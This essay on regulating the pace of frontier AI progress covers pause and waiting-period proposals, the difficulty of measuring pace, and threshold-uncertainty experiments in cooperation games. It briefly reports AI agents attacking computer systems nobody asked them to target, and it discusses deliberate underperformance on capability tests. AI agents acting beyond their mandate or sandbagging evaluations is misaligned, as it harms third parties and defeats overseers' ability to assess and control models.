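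With AI, protections have to adjust. If they take *L* months to build and the safety margin between the trigger and the danger point is *M* points, the fastest safe pace is *M*/*L* points a month. In the break-in example, the trigger is at 20 percent, the danger point is at 50 percent and the protections take six months, so the score can safely rise by 5 points a month. A pace limit doesn't remove the problem of not knowing the danger point, because *M* depends on it. But a slower pace gives more time to build protections, whatever the margin is.

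### What the 2026 proposals would limit

Willison reported that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, on 28 July. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* quotes their complaint that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to deliberately slow progress across the whole frontier. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not propose a limit. OpenAI endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes the company's view that the world may at some point need to slow the rate of progress.

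A week later the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts, published four possible limits in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes starting with the simplest, a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The pause would last only until a more flexible limit was ready.

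One limit on the pace of capability growth would reserve perhaps 70 percent of a company's compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research share, so it would gain little by using that compute to get ahead of competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to judge whether a project was really safety research. Another limit would allow companies to use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Lifland and colleagues recommend adopting one of these two limits.

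In the long run, Lifland and colleagues would prefer a cap on risk, for example less than 1 percent existential risk per month. A company that ran at that limit for a year would create a risk of about 11 percent, which few people would accept if a law stated it as an annual figure. They concede that risk estimates are subjective, which makes the cap vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

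Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the campaign in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including some at the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also asked for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss safety. Constantin points out that the EU already required much of what he described, but the duties she lists cover testing, security and incident reports, and none of them limits pace.

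Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlined five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, under which a company could not, for 60 to 90 days, use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, another principle would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

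The SAFE AI Act would give a federal body power over the pace of capability growth for the first time. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require companies to "specify ... and adhere to" bounds on the growth of capabilities or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

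| Proposal | What it limits | What someone has to measure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause (Lifland and colleagues) | All improvement of frontier models, including internal ones | Share of compute that serves customers | US government |
| Compute shares (Lifland and colleagues) | Compute left for private research and training | How the company uses its compute, with capability tests as a check | Government sets the shares, outside auditors check them |
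| Older models only (Lifland and colleagues) | Which models may do AI research | Date when each model finished training | US government |
| Risk cap (Lifland and colleagues) | Existential risk per month | Estimates by outside assessors | Government sets the cap |
| Waiting period (Amodei) | Use of a new model to improve its successors | Days since training, and whether the model is significantly more capable | Congress, with an agency able to lengthen the wait |
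| SAFE draft | Growth of capabilities, or inputs to development | Test scores, or inputs such as compute | CAISI |

### How much time a waiting period buys

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research to improve future models' capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

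Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if control is lost after six more generations of models, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay the loss by only 84 days. He generously assumes that research stops during each wait, but in fact the company can continue research with its older model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days delays the company by *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days, as long as the company doesn't finish the next generation with the older model before the wait ends.

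| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 to 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 to 45 days |
| 4 times as fast | 10 or 11 days | 45 to 68 days |

If each new model doubled the speed of research, the six short waits would gain six weeks in total, which is half of Häggström's figure. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would gain six to nine months in total.

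The delay is longest when a new model speeds up research most, so the rule becomes stricter after a jump in research ability, even an unpredicted one. It does not become stricter after a jump in other skills, such as breaking into networks. The rule also does not change the loop gain. If the gain is above 1, each round of AI-assisted research still adds more than the last, but the rounds take longer.

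Häggström compares Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and he wants the driver to stop. Slowing down protects a driver who can see far enough to brake in time, so Häggström's objection is convincing for abilities that appear without warning and weaker for those that tests can track. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits. He believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

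### Smaller steps before the 61 percent score

CAISI could limit inputs by capping how much compute a developer adds at each step. Suppose the developer in the break-in example increases its effective compute tenfold a year, or about 3.2-fold between models. If a rule limited each step to a 50 percent increase, the developer would need three steps instead of one. The table shows two ways the score could rise from 4 to 61 percent.

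| Compute, relative to the 4 percent model | Accuracy on each task step rises steadily | Skill appears all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 4% |
| 2.2 | 26% | 4% |
| 3.2 | 61% | 61% |

The rule works well if accuracy rises steadily. The third model passes the 20 percent trigger while still below the danger point of 50 percent, and the developer must start work on protections before training the next one. If the skill appears all at once, the score still rises by 57 points in one step. A limit of 10 percent per step would only produce more models that score 4 percent before the jump.

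More generally, if a score never rises by more than *S* points for each tenfold increase in compute, multiplying compute by *k* can raise it by at most *S* × log₁₀ *k* points. In the last stretch of the steady case, the score rises at a rate of about 210 points per tenfold increase, so the developer could add only about 12 percent more compute at a time to keep each gain below 10 points. With a true jump, *S* has no upper limit, so no step is small enough to guarantee a small gain. A regulator would therefore have to know in advance how steeply the ability will rise, which is nearly as hard as knowing where the danger point is.

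A change of method can also make a rule on inputs ineffective, so the rule should treat each new method as a separate step with its own round of tests.

### More tests and more time

Small steps still help when a jump comes. The first model with the dangerous skill will have at most 1.5 times the effective compute at which the skill appeared, compared with up to 3.2 times under the old steps. If the skill keeps improving after it appears, as the abilities that Du and colleagues studied did, the developer is more likely to find the skill while it is still weak.

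Small steps in compute also produce the models that forecasters need. On four tests, Snell and colleagues' method could predict a jump 1.9 to 4.3 times ahead in compute. A developer that increases compute 3.2-fold at each step could skip the whole warning range on the two tests where it is shortest. With 1.5-fold steps, at least one earlier model would fall within the range on each of the four tests.

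A cap on the size of each step does not guarantee time to respond, because a developer could take three small steps in a month, so the rule also needs a minimum interval between steps. An increase of 50 percent every two months compounds to about 11-fold a year, slightly faster than the developer's old pace. The same increase every four months compounds to 3.4-fold a year and leaves four months to act on each set of results. Since the protections take six months to build, the next step should also wait until they are finished. Otherwise the developer could train another model beyond the danger point while still building protections for the last one.

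A bound on capability growth would work differently. The developer learns the score only after training, so regulators can't prevent the jump, but they can delay the model's use. At 5 points a month, a rise of 57 points takes 11.4 months, counted from the last test at month 18. The developer could not use the 61 percent model until the middle of month 29, about two and a half weeks before the protections were ready. Without the bound, the developer could have used it at month 24. Thieves could still steal the model during the delay.

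### Can anyone measure the pace?

The best available measurement of pace is too imprecise to enforce a strict limit. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times. Because that range includes two, regulators could not use it to determine whether the company had broken a law against more than doubling the old pace. Cotra concluded from the evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold, which was a doubling of the pace. Anthropic's announcement four days later relied on expectations instead.

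Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes setting a threshold at the point where AI could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. A higher multiple is easier to distinguish from noise, but it allows more acceleration before any duty begins. By Cotra's calculations, Anthropic may already be close to the threefold threshold, although she uses a later baseline than 2020–23.

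The scale used to measure capability also causes problems, because a general index can miss a narrow jump and a single test can exaggerate one. Regulators can check dates and compute much more easily, which favours a waiting period or a limit on inputs. However, these rules may not limit the danger precisely.

### Costs, foreign rivals and hidden progress

Slower progress also delays benefits. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says a slowdown could postpone faster economic growth and new cures. It would therefore limit only the kinds of automated AI research that a careful analysis finds likely to pose severe risks, and only once they pass a threshold. Companies would then have incentives to move staff and compute to safety, resilience, or spreading existing AI more widely. Wider use would make up for some of the delayed benefits, because people can benefit much more from current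 models than they do today, but it would do little for patients whose treatment depends on a better model.

The benefit of a slowdown depends on how developers use the time. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of advanced AI. Anthropic has since given a small example of what a delay can achieve. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says this helped it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That number doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but Anthropic could find them without knowing where any danger point was.

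Such delays put a company at a competitive disadvantage. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rule that covered all of them would remove that disadvantage among American companies, but not against foreign ones. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months, so six weeks uses up between an eighth and a quarter of it, and six waits of 60 to 90 days could use up the rest.

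Lifland and colleagues reply that a domestic limit would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This is convincing only to the extent that Chinese developers copy American work rather than invent their own methods. The short lag of open-weight models is consistent with both copying and invention. Amodei would combine a slower pace with tighter export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also identifies the narrow supply chain for advanced chips as a source of leverage, but is much less hopeful about restraint between countries than about domestic regulation.

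A company could also break the limit in private while appearing to comply. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* points out that the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead of the others, which gives each of them a strong reason to cheat. Rivals would struggle to notice, according to Forethought. They can estimate how many chips a company has, and so rule out very fast progress that depends on more chips, but they can't detect better algorithms this way.

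Limits on pace therefore have to cover unreleased models, and someone has to be inside the company to check compliance. Lifland and colleagues would give auditors extensive internal access, Amodei wants evaluators to have access like that of employees, and the SAFE draft would station government evaluators in the companies. METR's work at Anthropic shows that inside access can reveal a change in pace that outsiders could not have established. But Anthropic redacted the published findings, so other companies could not have used them to confirm that Anthropic was keeping to a limit. Evaluators would need the right to report a breach to the regulator even when the supporting evidence is a trade secret.

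### Faster defences

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan favour preparing society for AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think changes in people and organisations will determine the pace of AI's effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume this would lead to superintelligence. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

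In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's related argument that the world already limits the speed of development, because products such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before they can improve, and people are reluctant to be the test subjects. This is plausible for an agent that books travel, but less reassuring about hacking, because a model can practise on copies of real software and an attacker doesn't have to wait for an institution such as a hospital to reorganise its work.

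Resilience still matters because, under the formula, faster preparation raises the fastest safe pace. If the developer and the hospitals can prepare in three months instead of six, that pace doubles from 5 to 10 points a month. The rise from 4 to 61 percent averages 9.5 points a month over the six months between tests, so a steady rise would fall just within the new limit. If the whole rise comes with one model, there are still three months of exposure while they prepare, unless the work began before the jump.

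Much of the work of preparing defences can begin early. Hospitals can patch their networks and practise recovering from an attack without knowing which model will be dangerous or when. It is harder to prepare for a system that its developer can't control, or for a new pathogen, since the necessary medicine may not exist. For those dangers, slower capability growth may be the only way to give defences time to catch up.

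## Will rivals keep to a limit whose place is uncertain?

A limit on the level or pace of AI gives little protection if one company keeps to it and its rivals don't. The economist Scott Barrett studied the same problem among countries trying to avoid a climate tipping point. He found that when countries know where the tipping point is, each has a selfish reason to stop short of it as long as the others do too. But if they are uncertain where it is, each can gain by doing slightly less than its share, and cooperation breaks down.

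### Why a known threshold is easier

Cutting emissions costs the country that does it and benefits everyone, so each country would rather leave the work to others. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, shows that a known threshold can change this. If countries are together cutting just enough to avoid a catastrophe, any country that cuts less brings it on itself as well as the others. A treaty then only has to coordinate cuts that countries already want to make.

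Barrett illustrates this with an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues. Six players had €40 each and ten rounds to pay into a common fund. If the fund ended below €120, each player had a 90 percent chance of losing their remaining money. Only five of the ten groups reached the target, probably because the players could not communicate. Barrett calculates that players would keep to a treaty under which each paid €20. If one player left, the other five would do best to reduce their total contribution to €84. The deserter could then pay the missing €36 or pay nothing and risk losing everything. Either way, the deserter could expect to keep €4, compared with €20 inside the treaty.

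When nobody knows where the threshold is, a country that cuts its emissions slightly less makes a catastrophe only slightly more likely, and it considers only its own share of the extra risk. Barrett finds that uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe matters much less. Whether the distribution of possible thresholds has thin or fat tails also makes little difference. Fat tails can justify a much lower trigger for a single regulator, but they don't make rivals more likely to respect it.

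### Ten players and 150 chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the argument on 500 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15.

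Suppose the threshold is 150 and everyone buys 15 chips. A player who buys one fewer saves €0.95 (the €1 price less the €0.05 return) but loses €15, so nobody has a reason to do it.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 140 to 160, and everyone buys 16 chips. Buying one fewer still saves €0.95, but it adds only a one-in-20 chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €0.75. On average, the player gains €0.20 and the other nine together lose €7.20. The same reasoning applies at 159 chips, 158 and so on, until the total falls below 140. The loss is then certain, and no player has a selfish reason to buy any chips.

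Withholding a chip saves a player €0.95 but carries an expected loss of €15 divided by the width of the range. The two amounts are equal when the range is 15.8 chips wide, so the theory predicts that groups can cooperate if the range is narrower and will fail if it is wider. Barrett and Dannenberg tested five ranges, all centred on 150, with ten groups for each. Players first announced a target for the group and a pledge of their own, neither binding.

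| Possible thresholds | Expected loss from one chip fewer | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145-to-155 game each had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss. When the range was only ten chips wider, every group suffered it. Players contributed more than the zero that the theory predicts, but in the widest range most bought either nothing or just the ten cheap chips. In the same researchers' earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), cooperation survived when players were unsure how large the loss would be.

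Barrett and Dannenberg apply the result to the zone of 350 to 550 ppm of carbon dioxide in the planetary boundaries method. Countries might do best as a group by keeping to the cautious limit of 350 ppm, but still go past 550 because each follows its own interest.

### Warnings that arrive halfway

Real negotiators may learn more about the threshold as they go. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in Australia play a ten-round game similar to Milinski's in groups of six. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a narrower range.

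| What groups knew in the second half | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 exactly | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 30% |
| $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The narrow warning clearly increased payments, but the rise in success from 30 to 70 percent could be due to chance, since each row has only ten groups. Even with that warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132, or $22 a player, that would have made them safe. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people cooperate more when facing an uncertain threshold than when there is none, so telling rivals about a danger still helps even if nobody knows where it begins.

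Other experiments mostly had similar results. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and groups did worst when they knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities of its possible values. Groups did better if members signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly. A short review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that unknown thresholds reduce cooperation, but findings are mixed on whether knowing the probabilities helps.

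A field experiment gives a more hopeful result. For *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (2020), Rocha, Schill and colleagues ran a fishing game with 256 Colombian fishers, who on average kept cooperating when they faced thresholds. People who live off a shared resource may have habits of restraint that students in a laboratory lack. Leading AI companies have dealt with each other for a much shorter time, and mostly as competitors.

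These games are good evidence about incentives because the researchers changed only what players knew about the threshold, and behaviour changed roughly as the theory predicts. But they are poor evidence about how large the effects would be among companies or states. A student who risks €15 has far less at stake than a company that risks its business or a state that fears an attack. Firms and states can also punish each other, bargain for years and make side payments. The width of uncertainty at which cooperation returns depends on the ratio of the possible loss to the gain from cheating, so a much larger loss could support cooperation under much wider uncertainty.

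Cooperation was easier in the laboratory than it would be in the AI industry, for two reasons. The players all believed the announced range, whereas AI companies can dispute any estimate of the danger point. The players also learned what the others had paid, but a company can't see how far its rivals have gone with unreleased models.

### Two companies at the same limit

AI companies can't make up for a rival's lack of restraint the way players in the chip game could make up for someone else's shortfall, because a single model past the danger point may be enough to cause the harm. Suppose two companies have stopped at 10^27 FLOP (all the figures are invented). If one goes on to 10^28, it takes business worth 5 from the other. If either passes the danger point, each loses 12. The table shows what happens if the danger point is known to be just above the limit, or is equally likely to be anywhere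 in the next two or three powers of ten.

| | Just above the limit | Within two powers of ten | Within three powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| One goes further | −7 for it, −17 for its rival | −1 for it, −11 for its rival | +1 for it, −9 for its rival |
| Both go further | −12 each | −6 each | −4 each |

In the first two columns, each company prefers to stop if it trusts the other to stop. In the last column, each does better by going further whatever its rival does, so both end up at −4 when they could have had 0. Sudden jumps widen the range in which the danger point could lie, which pushes companies towards the last column.

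If the loss were 20 instead of 12, neither company would want to go first, even in the last column. But if one did, the other would still follow, because in this game the second company adds no new danger and wins back its lost business. A company that sincerely believes AI might be catastrophic can therefore still race if it expects a rival to go ahead. The game slightly exaggerates the incentive to follow, because in reality two dangerous models give thieves two chances to steal one.

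### A number as a meeting point

Rivals can coordinate on an agreed number even when the point where danger starts is uncertain. Game theorists call an option focal if people settle on it because they expect others to. A limit of 10^25 FLOP can be useful in this way even if nobody believes danger starts there. Each company knows which limit the others have accepted, and an inspector can tell who has crossed it. Although Kopp and colleagues criticize the idea of tipping points, they accept that precise climate targets can be valuable milestones even though their physical consequences are uncertain.

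The number alone does not remove the temptation to cheat. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of the threshold is too weak a deterrent, countries need to enforce the agreement themselves. They give the example of the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. In the last column of the two-company game, a penalty of 2 for going further would make each company stop if it trusted its rival to stop, and a penalty above 5 would make it stop even if its rival did not. The EU can use access to its market to enforce its rules, since a foreign company that wants European customers has to accept them, but this does not work on a company that chooses not to offer its best model in Europe.

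Existing laws impose duties on companies that cross a compute threshold but do not require them to stop there, so a company would cheat by skimping on the duties. Rivals can agree to this kind of limit more easily, because the duties cost much less than stopping. Cheating is also harder to detect, because rivals can estimate the size of a training run but not how carefully a company tested the model.

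### Sacks's objection

People can also fight over the number itself. On 17 October 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, attacked the draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. He returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed figure, and reports his argument that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

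He is right about the direction of costs. The chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024 and cost about $3.5 million now. If prices keep falling at the same rate, they will cost less than $1 million by 2030. Fixed duties also burden small developers more. If compliance cost $1 million, it would add 29 percent to the price of a 10^25 run but only 0.3 percent to that of a 10^27 run.

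But the hundredfold gap between small developers and the frontier won't protect anyone for long. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed by two-thirds a year, a developer will be able to match today's 10^27 FLOP models with 10^25 FLOP in a little over four years. At the pace Cotra calculated for Anthropic, that would take 17 to 25 months. By then, the startups that the line eventually reaches could be training models as capable as those Sacks accepts regulating today.

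His alternative is for the companies to restrain themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September he told both to slow down without asking for anything in return, and said that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI. Barrett's argument counts heavily against slowing down voluntarily, because a company that stops alone ends up at −9 in the last column of the game. Liability is a better idea, because it increases what a company expects to lose. If it raised the loss from 12 to more than 15, neither company would go first. But a company can't pay for damage far beyond its assets, so liability deters least where the possible harm is greatest.

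Limits on harm lead to the same kind of dispute. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that $999 million and 49 deaths were apparently not a problem. Any exact limit looks arbitrary to someone just above or below it. A vague limit avoids this mockery, but rivals can't check whether anyone is keeping to it.

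### Training just below the line

A developer that planned a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could stop at 9.9 × 10^24 and avoid the duties under a 10^25 rule. It would give up about a sixth of its compute, which better algorithms would make up for in roughly two months at the threefold annual rate. It would gain by staying below the threshold if the duties delayed its release by three months, but would have little reason to do so if they took a week. Heavy duties at a single threshold therefore encourage developers to train models just below it, even without loopholes in how compute is counted. The EU's power to designate smaller models makes this less attractive.

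Deliberately underperforming on tests damages trust more because rivals find it harder to detect. An honest company that suspects the others of hiding their models' skills has less reason to report its own. Outside testing helps only if the company can't choose a lenient examiner. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI that evaluators, who would not need licences under Anthropic's draft, would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

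### The political cost of false alarms

A low trigger will mostly catch harmless models, even if regulators have put it in the right place. Suppose 20 models cross it each year and one in a hundred is dangerous. The chance that none of them is dangerous is 82 percent in the first year and 55 percent over three years. If none is, companies will have paid for every test, and legislators will have no dangerous model to point to when asked to justify the expense.

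False alarms could then weaken trust in later warnings. Kopp and colleagues raise this concern about climate warnings, as a hypothesis to test. Some politicians are ready to conclude that warnings about AI can't be trusted. In September, Sacks told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Lawmakers can then repeal the trigger before it has caught anything.

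Regulators can reduce this problem by explaining carefully what it means for a model to cross the threshold. Few people want to remove an airport scanner because it beeps at a belt buckle, since a beep only means that someone should check. If the law likewise describes the threshold as the point where a model gets reviewed, finding that a model is harmless is an ordinary result. But if officials describe every model above the threshold as dangerous, each harmless one is evidence that they were wrong.

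### A high line or a low one

The main argument for a higher threshold is that it would be easier to keep political support for it. A rule set at 10^27 FLOP would cover only a handful of companies, all of which could afford to meet strict requirements. With so few companies, each could watch the others more closely, and inspectors could spend longer with each. The rule would also flag fewer harmless models, and opponents couldn't object that it burdens startups. A strict rule that lasts ten years may well do more good than a broader one that Congress repeals after two. But a higher threshold can miss a larger number of dangerous models, especially as algorithms improve.

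A low threshold can avoid much of Sacks's objection if the first duties are light, such as notifying the regulator and running a short set of tests for dangerous skills. If these duties cost $20,000, they would add about 0.6 percent to the price of a 10^25 run, too little to make it worth staying below the threshold. The test results would also help experts narrow the range in which the danger point could lie, and narrowing that range restored cooperation in the experiments. The results are unlikely to narrow it enough for AI companies to restrain themselves, so the heavier duties would still need inspectors and penalties. Another of Milinski's experiments modestly supports starting early. Hurlstone and colleagues report that groups with an intermediate target to reach by the middle of the game were somewhat more likely to reach the final one.

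The case for the low threshold is better as long as its duties stay light, because Sacks's complaint is about cost and a regulator needs information from more than the few largest companies. But startups have reason to doubt that the duties will stay light. Once a law covers a company, later amendments can add an audit and then a licence without changing the threshold. Congress could reassure startups by capping the cost of the first duties in the statute and imposing heavier ones only after a worrying test result or at a second, higher threshold. Startups could then accept the low threshold without having to trust the agency's future leaders.
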